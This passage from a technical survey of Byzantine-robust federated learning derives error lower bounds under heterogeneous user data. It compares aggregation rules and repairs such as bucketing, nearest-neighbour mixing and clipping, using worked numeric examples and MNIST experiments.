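the same number as before. The two formulas differ in what they hold fixed. If Δ is fixed, a smaller honest minority also means a smaller G, and the possible error shrinks in proportion to δ. If only G is fixed, a smaller minority can lie farther out, and the error shrinks only in proportion to √δ. This is the same √δ as for i.i.d. data with bounded variance, with G in the place of σ.

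### From averages to trained models

The example concerns a single average, but training takes many steps, and the server can query every user at each one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that these repeated queries do not make the problem easier. They consider users who train together without a central server, over a network where messages may arrive late, and compare two tasks.

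In averaging agreement, each honest user starts with a vector, and the users exchange messages until their vectors nearly coincide. The average $\bar y$ of the final vectors must stay close to the average $\bar x$ of the honest starting vectors:

$$\lVert \bar y - \bar x\rVert \le C\,D ,$$

where D is the largest distance between two honest starting vectors. In collaborative learning, the users look for a common model at which the average honest gradient is no longer than about C·K, where K is the largest difference between two honest users' gradients at the same model. A solution to either task with a constant C yields a solution to the other with practically the same C.

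Users can learn with an averaging method by agreeing on an average gradient at every step and then averaging their models to keep them from drifting apart. Conversely, they can average with a learning method by giving user i the loss ‖θ − x_i‖², where x_i is that user's starting vector. The model that minimises the honest users' average loss is then the mean of their vectors. Anyone who can train robustly can therefore also average robustly, so every limit on averaging is also a limit on learning.

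If all messages arrive on time, C cannot be smaller than f/(n − f), or 0.111 with ten hostile users out of 100. In the opening example the honest users are up to D = 2 apart, so the smallest possible C allows an error of 0.222, twice the floor calculated above. The allowed error is larger because the guarantee requires it to be proportional to the actual disagreement between honest users, and therefore zero when they all agree. A method that meets this requirement must return −1 in the example, which is wrong by 0.222 if the minority is honest.

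The robustness coefficient κ, which Allouah and colleagues use to grade aggregation rules, works in the same way. It limits a rule's squared error to κ times the spread of the honest vectors. If the minority is honest, the spread is 0.395 and the answer −1 has a squared error of 0.0494, so a rule that gives this answer needs a κ of at least 0.0494/0.395 = 0.125. This equals f/(n − 2f), the smallest κ that any rule can have.

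If messages can be delayed, the smallest possible C doubles to 2f/(n − f), or 0.222. A user can't wait for all 100 messages, because the hostile users may never send theirs. It has to act on the first 90, and the ten still missing may come from honest users. If a third or more of the users are hostile, no method works in this setting.

### Why more data and longer training do not help

More data per user removes only the part of G that is sampling noise. The values −1 and +1 in the example could be averages over any amount of data, and if an honest user's true mean is +1, a million more data points will not change that. More users of each kind do not help either. With 900 users at −1, 100 at +1 and 100 hostile, the floor is still 0.111.

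Longer training fails for a similar reason. The server can request gradients at as many models as it likes, but a hostile user can always answer as an honest user with a particular dataset would, so the server sees the same exchange in both cases. Even access to the raw data would not let the server identify hostile users, since they can supply data that matches their answers. Karimireddy and colleagues stress that their lower bound does not depend on how many gradients users compute or how long the algorithm runs.

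Their upper bound shows which part of the error training can remove. After T steps with a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient is at most of order

$$\delta G^2 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}\sqrt{\delta+\frac1n} + \frac1T ,$$

leaving out constants. Here σ² is the variance that arises because each user computes the gradient from a random part of their data at each step. A hundred times as many steps reduce the term with σ to a tenth and the last term to a hundredth. The term δG² stays the same.

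Variance reduction methods make each user's gradient less noisy. For example, each user can apply momentum, which averages gradients over about ten steps if the averaging weight is 0.9. These methods are useful if all users have the same distribution, because hostile users can then hide only in the noise. Without noise, the honest gradients coincide, and an honest majority is easy to find. When users differ, averaging one user's gradients over time brings the result closer to that user's own mean, but not to other users' means.

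*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with only two honest users, whose losses are

$$\frac{\mu+a}{2}x^2 + bx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mu-a}{2}x^2 - bx .$$

The two users' loss functions average to μx²/2, which is smallest at x = 0, where one user's gradient is +b and the other's is −b. An aggregation rule can satisfy the standard robustness condition and still turn training into ordinary gradient descent on a different function, whose minimum lies elsewhere. Adding momentum changes the path, but training still reaches the same wrong minimum. The two-case argument is more general than this result because it covers every possible method, not just training with rules that meet the condition.

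### When only a few honest users have relevant data

A bound in terms of G alone assumes that the spread of honest gradients is limited at every possible model. Allouah and colleagues show that even a simple regression violates this assumption. Two honest users, each with a single data point, fit the line y = θx by least squares. One has the input 1 and the target 0, so the loss is θ²/2 and the gradient is θ. The other has the input 0 and the target 1. The prediction for this point is 0 for every θ, so the gradient is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows. No finite G bounds this spread, so guarantees that use G alone do not apply to these users.

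However, the spread always equals the square of the average gradient. The condition with both constants allows a spread of up to G² plus B² times that square, so it holds with G = 0 and B = 1. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) calls this condition the standard way to model differences between users.

B is large when a few honest users have data on some matter that doesn't affect the other users' losses. Suppose that only ten of 90 honest users have text in a certain dialect, and that one parameter of the model affects only this dialect. At some value of the parameter, these ten users have gradient g and the other 80 have gradient zero. The average gradient is then g/9 and the spread is 8g²/81, which is eight times the square of the average, so B² = 8.

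Now ten hostile users also claim to write the dialect, and they pull the parameter towards a different value. There are ten users on each side and 80 who are indifferent, so the server cannot tell which group is honest. The two values can be any distance apart, because the users within each group agree and the indifferent users have zero gradient at every value. The error therefore has no limit, even though only a tenth of the users are hostile and G is zero.

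Allouah and colleagues prove the general result. If the average honest loss has curvature at least μ, and G is above zero, a method can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 .$$

With B² = 8 the breakdown point is 1/10, as in the dialect example. The table shows how this point falls as B grows, and what happens to the factor multiplying G²/(8μ) when ten of 100 users are hostile.

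| B | Breakdown point | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| 2.8 | 0.102 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1/11 | No finite bound |

Most of the increase happens near the breakdown point. The floor only doubles between B = 0 and B = 2, but it rises by a factor of 25 between B = 2 and B = 2.8.

The proof again compares two cases. It divides the users into three groups with the losses

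$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-z\rVert^2 ,\qquad \frac{1}{2K}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,\qquad \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

With n = 100 and f = 10, ten users want the model z and have a steep loss, 80 mildly prefer the model 0, and ten strongly prefer 0. The hostile users are one of the two groups of ten. If they are the ten who strongly prefer 0, the best honest model is

$$\frac{f\alpha}{f\alpha + (n-2f)/K}\,z ,$$

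which is close to z when K is large, because the 80 then hardly care. If the hostile users are the ten at z, the best honest model is 0. Whatever the server chooses is at least half this distance from one of the two.

The constant B limits how much steeper the strong preferences can be than the mild ones, and G limits the length of z. If B = 0, all users must have equally steep losses, and the construction is the opening example with its two points shifted. The bound is exact in that case, where (1/8) · 0.125 · 0.395 = 0.0062 = ½ · 0.111². Once f/n reaches the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), K can be arbitrarily large, and ‖z‖² can grow in proportion to it. For B = 3 and μ = G = 1, setting K = 14,400 puts z at a distance of 10 and makes an excess loss of about 12.5 unavoidable. Multiplying K by 100 multiplies that loss by 100. Below the breakdown point, B limits K, and the best choice of K within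 that limit gives the formula for ε.

For neural networks, whose losses have no single curvature μ, the corresponding lower bound on the squared gradient is ¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G². Robust gradient descent achieves errors of the same order as these lower bounds.

It is harder to say how large B is in practice. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the largest curvature of any honest user's loss. This formula can overestimate B. In the regression with two users, it gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough. If L is 50 times μ, it gives B² = 99 and a breakdown point of about 1%, but the true B may be much smaller.

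The theorem is also a worst-case result, guaranteeing only that for each G and B some set of users defeats every method. Allouah and colleagues tested for the effect on handwritten digits, with ten honest users who each had images of a single digit and hostile users who sent reversed gradients. Four robust rules, each combined with a step that first averages similar updates, all failed once more than a quarter of the users were hostile. A breakdown point of 1/4 corresponds to B² = 2. The result fits the theorem better than the old limit of 1/2, although it does not prove that every rule would fail there.

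### When the floor vanishes

Under some conditions, honest users can differ without making any error unavoidable. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes one such condition, 2f-redundancy, which Gupta and Vaidya introduced. It requires that any n − 2f or more honest users, taken together, have the same best models as all the honest users. With n = 100 users, f = 10 of them hostile, any 80 of the 90 honest users must lead to the same result as all 90. Resilience similarly limits how far a mean moves when some honest points are lost, but 2f-redundancy requires that the result not move at all.

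According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), a method can find the honest users' best model exactly if and only if this condition holds. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) adds that the condition is also necessary when there is no central server. The opening example does not meet the condition, because removing the ten honest users at +1 moves the mean from −0.778 to −1.

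*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that users with the same distribution trivially satisfy the 2f-redundancy condition. Users with different data can satisfy it too, if every group of n − 2f honest users has enough information to solve the whole problem. Suppose everyone's labels follow the same linear rule without error, and each person has seen only some kinds of input. If every group of 80 among the 90 honest users has seen enough inputs to determine the rule, the other ten are redundant.

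Label errors disturb this, because each group of 80 then arrives at a slightly different rule. An approximate version of the condition covers such cases by requiring the best models of any sufficiently large group to lie within a distance ε of the honest users' best model. A deterministic method can then get close to that model, with an error that depends on ε. In the opening example ε is 0.222, so the approximate condition holds, but the original error returns.

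If at least one user may be hostile and the losses are differentiable, exact redundancy requires the common model to suit every honest user individually. At the best model, the honest gradients add up to zero. The best model must stay the same if any one honest user leaves, so the remaining gradients must also add up to zero there. The gradient of the user who left must therefore have been zero too.

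Karimireddy and colleagues consider overparameterised models, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Such a model may be able to fit all honest users at once, in which case every honest gradient is zero at the best model and G = 0. As training approaches this model, the honest gradients shrink together and a harmful update becomes easier to recognise, as long as the aggregation rule adapts to the shrinking spread. They prove that in this case training can reduce the average gradient to zero despite the hostile users, at a rate similar to that for i.i.d. data.

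The theorem also requires

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta} ,$$

where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and a tenth of the users hostile, B must be below 0.41. Much of this strictness probably comes from the method of proof. The analysis by Allouah and colleagues requires only κB² < 1, which with the best possible κ of 0.125 allows any B² below 8.

Some limit on B is unavoidable, though, as the dialect example shows. A flexible model could fit all 90 honest users, making G zero, but ten hostile users could still make the error as large as they like. Flexibility may even increase B. If each honest user mainly affects different parameters, their gradients are nearly perpendicular. For exactly perpendicular gradients of equal length, the spread is 89 times the squared length of the average gradient, so B² is at least 89 and the breakdown point is at most 1/91.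 Updates in real federated tasks are often nearly perpendicular, although sampling noise may account for much of that.

Neither redundancy nor flexibility helps when users give contradictory answers to the same question. If the model gives "Federer" probability p, the two kinds of fan in the divided tennis population have gradients p − 1 and p, which cannot both be zero. More parameters do not help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two kinds of fan. The population is not redundant either, since removing ten fans of one player changes the best p. Karimireddy and colleagues expect the overparameterised case to hold in most realistic settings. That is plausible for photographs of animals, which most people would label alike, but not for matters of taste or opinion.

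Changing the loss can remove some of the differences between honest users' gradients. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) has users weight their examples so that every class contributes equally to each user's loss, regardless of how often it appears in their data. If the examples within a class come from the same distribution for all users, honest users' gradients converge to the same value as they collect more data. For example, this works when users photograph different animals but label them the same way.

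Suppose instead that half the users write "Federer" in 90% of their completions and the other half in 10%. With enough data, the same weighting makes their gradients agree, but only by replacing each user's preference with a common target share, which someone still has to choose. If the target is the average of the shares all users report, a hostile tenth of users can report 0% and lower the target that the honest gradients agree on from 50% to 45%.

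## How aggregation rules fail on mixed data, and how far repairs go

No method can get below the error floor, but the rules that servers commonly use in place of the mean often stay far above it. Suppose 51 users send +1, 50 users send −1, and the server allows for ten hostile users among the 101. If all ten sent +1, the mean of the honest users' values is −9/91, or −0.10. If all ten sent −1, it is 11/91, or 0.12. Any other split of the ten gives a mean in between, so a server that outputs 0.01 is never off by more than about 0.11. The median of all 101 values is +1, which is off by at least 0.88.

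Krum also returns +1, because it has to return one of the contributions. The geometric median does too, because for numbers on a line it is the ordinary median. If a single user moves from +1 to −1, all three rules switch to −1. The trimmed mean does much better. It drops ten values at each end and averages the remaining 41 at +1 and 40 at −1, which gives 0.01.

Karimireddy and colleagues use a population of this kind to explain the failure. Krum and the medians take a typical user's gradient as an estimate of the average. The estimate is close if honest users differ only by noise, but in a divided population no user is typical and no user's gradient is near the average.

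The robustness coefficient κ, which limits a rule's squared error to κ times the honest spread, measures this weakness. In the example, the median's squared error and the honest spread are both about 1, so the median's κ cannot be much below 1. This is true even if the server allows for only one hostile user, when the smallest κ any rule could have is 1/99. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds on κ with the same pattern. As the hostile fraction falls, the bounds for Krum and the two medians stay of order 1, while the bound for the trimmed mean shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the smallest possible κ does.

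A robust rule loses some accuracy even when nobody attacks. Suppose 90 honest users send −1 and ten honest users send +1, so the true mean is −0.8. A rule with a finite κ for f = 10 must still return −1, in case the ten are hostile. Its squared error is 0.04, one ninth of the spread of 0.36. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Yang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in general, no robust rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(n − f) times the spread, even without attackers.

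### Handwritten digits, with and without an attack

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To create mixed data, they sorted the images by digit and gave each user one consecutive block, so most users held a single digit. In the first test, no users were hostile, but each digit had about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. With 24 users (the number in the paper's list of settings, though its main text says 20), about twelve hold the most common digit, six the next and three the third. The remaining three users hold the seven rarest digits.

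In a second test, all digits were equally common and five of the 25 users were hostile. These five only copied the update of one honest user in every round. The table shows the percentage accuracy on new images, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | No attacker, identical users | No attacker, mixed users | Five copiers, identical users | Five copiers, mixed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
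| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Median (per parameter) | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |

The first test ran for 4,500 steps and the second for only 600, so the two are not comparable. Within each test, all three robust rules come close to the mean when users are identical but fall well behind it when users differ.

Accuracy in the first test overstates how good the models were, because the test images had the same uneven mix of digits as the training images. The two most common digits made up about three quarters of the test images, and the three most common about seven eighths. A model that recognised only two or three digits would therefore score roughly 80% or 90%, which is how Karimireddy and colleagues interpret these scores. When the mean was used instead, the model learned the rare digits from the same users. Identical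 users can cause a similar failure if each computes gradients from one image at a time. Larger batches fix that failure, but they make no difference when users hold different digits.

The copying attack works by making the copied user look typical. In the second test, two honest users hold each digit, and five copies of one user raise that digit's share to seven of 25 users. The plain mean gives the copied digit too much weight, but it still includes every honest update, and the model learns all ten digits. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. Each of the six identical updates has five neighbours at distance zero, so Krum is likely to pick the copied user's update round after round.

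The same thing happens in one dimension. If 45 honest users send +1, 45 send −1 and ten hostile users copy the +1, the mean moves from 0 to 0.1 and the median moves to +1. No filter could identify the copies by their content, since they are identical to honest updates.

The plain mean is still no defence, because a single hostile user can set it to any value. But the experiment shows that a robust rule can make a harmless attack damaging.

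### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Extreme values from an attacker are easy to discard. Subtler attacks use values that an honest user might have sent, but all the hostile users shift their values in the same direction in every round. No single round looks suspicious, but the small errors add up over hundreds of steps. The more honest updates vary, the further hostile users can shift theirs.

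The two best-known attacks of this kind, "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation (also known as "Fall of Empires"), date from the years when most defences assumed identical users. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) recalibrated both to the larger spread of mixed data. This made them significantly more effective, and they often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks designed for mixed data. They are also more practical, since specialised attacks often need access to other users' gradients or computationally intensive optimisation.

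The same work ran these tests on standard benchmark datasets, divided among users in several ways, and warned of a false sense of security about current defences. A defence that survived an attack tuned to identical users may have faced only a weak version of that attack. The reliability of the experiments on repairs therefore depends on how well the experimenters tuned the attacks.

### Bucketing

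Karimireddy and colleagues propose adding one step before the aggregation rule. In each round, the server shuffles the users, puts them into buckets of s, and averages the updates in each bucket. It then applies Krum or a median to the bucket averages. A bucket with one user at +1 and one at −1 contributes 0, which is close to the mean even though no user sent it.

An average of s independent values has 1/s of the variance of a single value. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a corresponding result for users who differ. The expected squared distance between two buckets that contain only honest users is at most 1/s of the expected squared distance between two honest users. But one hostile user can corrupt a whole bucket. If every hostile user lands in a different bucket, f of the n/s buckets are corrupted, and the hostile share rises from δ = f/n to sδ.

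With 45 honest users at +1, 45 at −1, ten hostile users and s = 2, the server has 50 buckets, of which at most ten contain a hostile user. Of the other 40, about ten are at −1, twenty at 0 and ten at +1. Even if the ten buckets with hostile users all lie far above +1, the median bucket is at 0, the mean of the honest users. Without buckets, the median would be +1.

The guarantee requires sδ to stay below the share of bad inputs that the rule can handle, which in this analysis is 1/4 for Krum and 1/2 for the two medians. With the largest s this allows, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median is of order δ times the spread, the same order as the floor. The bound for the coordinate-wise median has an additional factor d, the number of parameters, which Karimireddy and colleagues suspected came from how they measured noise. Allouah and colleagues' later analysis of that rule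 does not have this factor. When very few users are hostile, the buckets can be large, and the result approaches the plain mean.

In the test with five copiers, grouping users into buckets of two raised Krum's accuracy from 37.33% to 53.15%, the median's from 64.27% to 78.60% and the geometric median's from 78.93% to 91.17%. In the test without an attacker, it raised the three rules' accuracy to 93.27%, 95.59% and 97.34%. Krum remained the weakest under attack, probably because its guarantee doesn't cover this setting. The five copiers can spoil up to five of the 13 buckets formed from the 25 users, or 38%, which is within the limit for the medians but above Krum's limit of 25%.

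Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which users Krum selected in a run where the hostile users trained on wrong labels. Krum chose hostile users almost every time without buckets, but buckets of two or three spread its choices more evenly over the honest users.

The theorem limits the error only on average over random shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can still give a bad step. Allouah and colleagues object that this randomness remains even if every user computes exact gradients. The method also tolerates fewer hostile users. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that with s = 2, a rule that could withstand almost half the users being hostile may fail at a quarter.

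### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace the random buckets with a deterministic step. The server replaces each user's update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies the aggregation rule to the n averages. Because each average covers most of the users, the averages lie much closer together than the original updates do.

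In the population with 45 honest users at +1, 45 at −1 and ten hostile users who also send +1, each average covers the 90 nearest values. A user at +1 gets the average of 55 values of +1 and 35 of −1, which is 0.22. A user at −1 gets the average of 45 of each, which is 0. The median of the mixed values is therefore 0.22 instead of 1. The server cannot tell which users are hostile, so as far as it knows the honest mean could be anything from 0 to 0.22, and the median now falls within that range. If the hostile users send 1,000 instead, no honest user has them among the 90 nearest, so all 90 honest averages are 0 and the median is also 0.

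Mixing does not help when 90 users are at −1 and ten are at +1. The 90 users stay at −1 because their 90 nearest neighbours all have that value, so the median is still −1. If the ten are honest and ten of the 90 are hostile, the honest mean is −0.78 and the error is still 0.22. The lower bound comes from this case, and no repair can remove the error.

The general theorem says that if a rule has the coefficient κ, the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

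$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

For gradient descent with exact gradients on smooth losses, Allouah and colleagues show that after T steps the squared length of the average honest gradient at the chosen model is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\Delta_0}{T} ,$$

where Δ₀ is the amount by which the starting loss exceeds the lowest possible loss and L limits the curvature. With mixing, the first term is of order (f/n)G², which matches the floor, provided that κ was of order 1 to begin with. Unlike the guarantee for bucketing, this one holds in every run. It assumes B = 0, meaning that one constant G limits the honest spread at every model, and the server must know an upper limit on f.

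Wang and colleagues note that, because of the factor 8, mixing improves a rule's bound only if δ is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than 1/9 for every κ. The table applies this condition to 100 users, using the constants they list for each rule.

| Rule | κ bound with 1 hostile user | After mixing | κ bound with 10 hostile users | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.06 | 0.57 | 6.75 | 6.89 |
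| Either median | 4.08 | 0.41 | 5.06 | 5.39 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Smallest possible | 0.01 | – | 0.125 | – |

With one hostile user in 100, mixing improves the guarantees of Krum and the medians about tenfold. With ten in 100, it makes all of them worse, some only slightly. These guarantees are upper bounds on the error, and the actual errors may be much smaller. With mixing, the upper bounds scale with the fraction of hostile users, f/n, in the same way as the lower bound, but they can be forty or more times larger.

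Experimental results are more favourable. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 users, four of them hostile, and divided the digits using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. They used five attacks, including copying and their own optimised versions of the two spread-based attacks. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Plain averaging without hostile users reached 98.03%.

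| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Median (per parameter) | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

Krum alone did no better than guessing. The trimmed mean, whose κ has the right order without any repair, also did badly unless mixing came first. Allouah and colleagues' worst-case theorem does not predict this improvement, so they suggest that only an average-case analysis could explain it. Mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy against the "A Little Is Enough" attack from 92.01% to 81.26%, but without mixing its accuracy was only 57.86% against an attack that reverses the sign of gradients.

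The copying attack was much weaker in these tests than in the earlier ones, and Krum alone reached 86.78% accuracy. In these tests, users combined gradients from many steps, the data was split differently, and the reported accuracy is the highest reached at any point in training, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last 150 steps. Reporting the highest accuracy makes unstable methods look better than they would be in practice, because a real server would need clean test data to find that point.

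The cause of the 19-point gap between the best repaired rule and the run without hostile users is hard to determine. With four hostile users in 17, the breakdown-point theorem in *Robust Distributed Learning* allows a guarantee only if B² is below 2.25. Thirteen honest users with nearly perpendicular gradients would have a B² near 12, so the test may fall outside the conditions under which any method can have a guarantee. In that paper's experiment on digits, all four rules failed once more than a quarter of the users were hostile, even with nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages similar updates.

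On CIFAR-10, the comparison used two hostile users out of 17 and split the data less unevenly between users. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack at α = 1, bucketing with the median or the geometric median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while every rule with mixing did far better. When the hostile users instead trained on wrong labels, every combination learned.

All of these accuracy figures come from small image datasets that the experimenters divided among 17 to 25 simulated users. Like other artificial splits, these produce the easier kind of heterogeneity, in which honest users don't contradict each other and a single good model would suit everybody.

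Mixing also takes more computation than a median, because the server has to compare every pair of users. A Gboard round with 500 phones requires about 125,000 comparisons of vectors with 1.4 million entries, and a round with 6,500 phones requires about 21 million. Krum requires the same comparisons, and both methods need the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### Clipping and truncated losses

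Centred clipping takes a different approach and keeps every user, but limits how far each can move the result. The server starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and computes

$$v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{R}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right) .$$

An update within distance R of the guess counts in full. A more distant update counts as if it lay at distance R in the same direction, so no user can move the result by more than R/n.

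In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on digits, centred clipping did better than the other robust rules. On mixed data, it scored 98.78% without an attacker and 91.53% with five copiers, or 92.56% when combined with buckets of two. The copiers made up 20% of users, more than the 10% maximum covered by the guarantee. The clipping radius R is hard to choose, because it should depend on how much honest users differ. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple fixed formula and did not settle how to choose R automatically.

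Wang and colleagues have since extended the guarantee to every hostile fraction below one half. Their radius is

$$R^2 = \frac{n-f}{f}\times(\text{mean squared distance of honest updates from } v) .$$

At most f honest users can lie outside this radius, since otherwise the honest users' mean squared distance would be larger than it is. The server doesn't know who is honest, so it can't compute the formula and has to estimate the distance. With the exact radius, the bound on κ is 0.05 for one hostile user in 100 and 1.0 for ten.

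They also prove that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to R and linearly beyond it. Because this loss never stops growing, even a very distant update still affects the result. For example, there might be 45 honest users at +1, 45 at −1 and ten hostile users at 1,000. If clipping starts from the true mean, v = 0, the radius is 3, so each hostile user adds 3/100 and the result moves to 0.3. After more rounds, it settles at 0.354.

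Wang and colleagues present this bias as the reason clipping fails on very mixed data. But the squared bias here is 0.354² = 0.125. With an honest spread of 1, this is exactly the smallest κ for ten hostile users in 100, so clipping does no worse in this example than the best worst-case guarantee allows. The problem is that the hostile users cause this worst-case error even though they are easy to recognise.

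Their alternative is a truncated quadratic loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to a radius R and is constant beyond it, so updates outside the radius have no influence. In the example, the ten values of 1,000 drop out and the result stays at 0. In a simulation with nine hostile points out of 19, clipping moved away from the honest mean even when it started there, while the truncated rule converged towards it. For ten hostile users in 100, their bound on the truncated rule's error tends to half the square root of the spread, which corresponds to κ = 0.25, twice the minimum. The proof assumes that honest updates are independent and bounded and that the radius is set correctly. They report better accuracy than competing rules in most of their tests, which again used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

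Truncation does not stop hostile users who stay inside the radius. Ten hostile users who each send a value just under 3 count in full and move the result from 0 to almost 0.3. Truncation also removes all influence from honest users whose rare data puts them far from everyone else, while clipping leaves them some.

In another form of clipping, the server shortens long updates before it applies a robust rule. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result that a fixed length limit can destroy the rule's guarantee. For example, suppose all honest users send the same gradient of length 10 and the limit is 1. Because the honest gradients are identical, a robust rule should return that gradient exactly, but after clipping the result has length 1. The same 2025 work proposed adaptive clipping, in which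 the limit changes during training.

### Momentum and the noise within each user

The floor of order δG² comes from differences between users, but an aggregation rule also sees the noise from the small random batches on which users compute their gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (published in April 2026) gives bounds that cover both sources together. For smooth losses and a rule with coefficient κ, the part of the squared gradient that remains after long training is of order

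$$\frac{\kappa\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2} \quad\text{without momentum,}\qquad \frac{\kappa\,G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\quad\text{with it.}$$

Here each user applies momentum, sending a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. This removes the noise from the final error but does not improve the convergence rate. Both expressions require κB² to be below a constant, so a less accurate rule tolerates less heterogeneity. B² can be at most about 1 when κ is near 1, but it can approach 8 with the best possible κ for ten hostile users in 100.

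The same work proves lower bounds that match these expressions, which earlier analyses had not done for general κ and B. The proof uses an artificial aggregation rule that always errs in a harmful direction, by as much as its κ permits. This shows that no better guarantee can be derived from κ alone, though a particular rule, such as the geometric median, may still do better than the guarantee.

It matters whether gradients are averaged over rounds before or after aggregation. Server-side momentum, which Hsu and colleagues used to improve their model of wildlife photographs, averages the results of aggregation over several rounds. User-side momentum averages each user's gradients before the aggregation rule compares them. Suppose a tenth of the users are hostile and push in the same direction in every round. If honest gradients follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the hostile users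 shift the median by 0.14σ each time. Averaging the medians from ten rounds leaves the same 0.14σ error, because every median is shifted in the same direction.

User-side momentum with a weight of 0.9 on the past reduces the variance of independent noise to 1/19, as long as the model changes little over the rounds involved. The possible shift is then 0.14σ/√19, or 0.03σ. If the users' true gradients also differ, with standard deviation τ, the shift is

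$$0.14\,\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{19}} .$$

This is the formula for users who average m data points, with 19 in place of m. Again, the part from τ does not shrink.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* tested the separation on MNIST with 17 users. The first tests had no attackers. With very uneven splits of the data (α = 0.1) and batches of 64 images, user-side momentum made almost no difference, and every robust rule stayed visibly behind plain averaging. With nearly even splits (α = 10) and batches of one image, momentum brought the robust rules from far behind plain averaging to close to it. In tests that combined uneven splits, batches of one image and four hostile users, momentum helped under each of three attacks, but a gap remained. Tests on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 gave the same pattern.

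### How the spread changes during training

The constants G and B describe the worst case over all models that training might produce. Toso and colleagues instead calculate the spread from the data, for regression problems in which each honest user has their own true rule. In every round, each user draws a fresh batch of m data points.

A case with one parameter shows the mechanism. Half the users generate their labels by y = x and the other half by y = −x, without errors, and the inputs follow a standard bell curve. The model predicts θx, and the loss is the squared error. A user whose true parameter is θᵢ then has the gradient 2(θ − θᵢ) times the average of x² in their batch. That average is 1 for unlimited data and varies around 1 with variance 2/m otherwise. The spread of the gradients works out as

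$$4 + \frac{8\,(\theta^2+1)}{m} .$$

If training starts at θ = 10, the spread with m = 100 falls from about 12 to 4.08 at the best common model, θ = 0. With m = 10,000, it falls from 4.08 to 4.00. The difference between the two groups contributes a constant 4. The rest is sampling noise, which shrinks as training approaches the best model and as batches grow.

The general result for linear regression has the same form. G² consists of the average squared distance between users' true parameters and a term for label errors that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. B² is of order 1/m, so for any fixed κ, large enough batches make κB² as small as required. Toso and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear models under additional conditions on the loss. In both cases, even arbitrarily large batches leave an error proportional to κ times the differences between users' true rules.

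This result is compatible with the theorem that a large B makes robust learning impossible, because the two concern different populations. Toso and colleagues assume that inputs vary equally in every direction for every honest user, so that everyone has data on every parameter. In the dialect example, B² was 8 because 80 of the 90 honest users had no text in the dialect, and larger batches from those 80 users would still contain none. Toso and colleagues also assume fresh data in every round, which is a strong assumption for a phone that holds 400 sentences, and they leave fixed local datasets to future work.

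## Whether poisoned data can do as much harm as forged updates

The lower bounds assume a hostile user can send any vector, which in practice requires breaking into the software on a phone. Typing false text is much easier, but the phone then computes the update, which limits what reaches the server. In the tennis example, no text can push a user's gradient above 1 or below −1. With plain averaging, a hostile tenth of users who always type "Nadal" can only lower "Federer" from 50% to 45% in the divided population, whereas a single forged update could move the model anywhere.

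The lower bounds still hold when hostile users can only poison their data, because the hostile users in the two-case argument only imitate honest users who have different data. This leaves open how much more harm hostile users can do by forging updates.
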